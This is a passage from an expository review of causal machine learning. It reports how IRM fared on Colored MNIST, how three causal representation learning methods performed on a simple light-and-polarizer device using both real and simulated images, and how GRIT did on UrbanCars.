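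The argument is convincing as a criticism of the tests, but it can't fully explain why causal methods fail. Colored MNIST does contain a reversal, but IRM did no better than ERM there unless its settings came from the test domain. Choosing tests for their reversals also doesn't show how common reversals are in practice. Nastl and Hardt mention two medical tasks where earlier work suggests that causal methods could help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of record system.

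### Recovering causes from raw data

Tables come with named columns, but with images a system first has to work out what the variables are, a task called causal representation learning. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods for this task on a device simple enough that the right answer is known. In the device, light from a lamp passes through two rotating polarizing filters to a camera. The picture is determined by the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The methods had to recover these five settings from the images and, in some cases, from other sensor readings. To separate the effects of real equipment from other problems, Gamella and colleagues also tested each method on noise-free data from a simulator.

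The first method compares images from environments where someone has intervened on one setting at a time. On simulated images, its variables had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings, but only 0.29 on real images. It also produced a very different causal graph in each of five runs on the real images. The main difference between the two datasets was noise from the lamp and camera, so the method is probably very sensitive to noise.

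The second method looks for information shared by two kinds of measurement. It recovered the colors but not the filter angles, even though one of the measurements gave the angles almost exactly. The images also contained the angles, since a supervised network of the same design could extract them. The third method uses sequences of images with a record of which setting changed at each step. It failed about equally on real and simulated data, with average $R^2$ values of 0.09 and 0.12 between its variables and the matching settings.

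Gamella and colleagues reproduced earlier results with each method and searched widely for good settings, so simple errors in their setup are unlikely to explain the failures. They couldn't rule out that another network design or more data would help the second and third methods. A method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail on harder problems, but one that succeeds might still fail elsewhere.

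Causal ideas have worked better when people supply the causal knowledge. On UrbanCars, for example, GRIT far outperformed an ordinary classifier that used the same pre-trained features. GRIT relied on matched pairs of pictures, and whoever made the pairs had already decided which differences between pictures were irrelevant.
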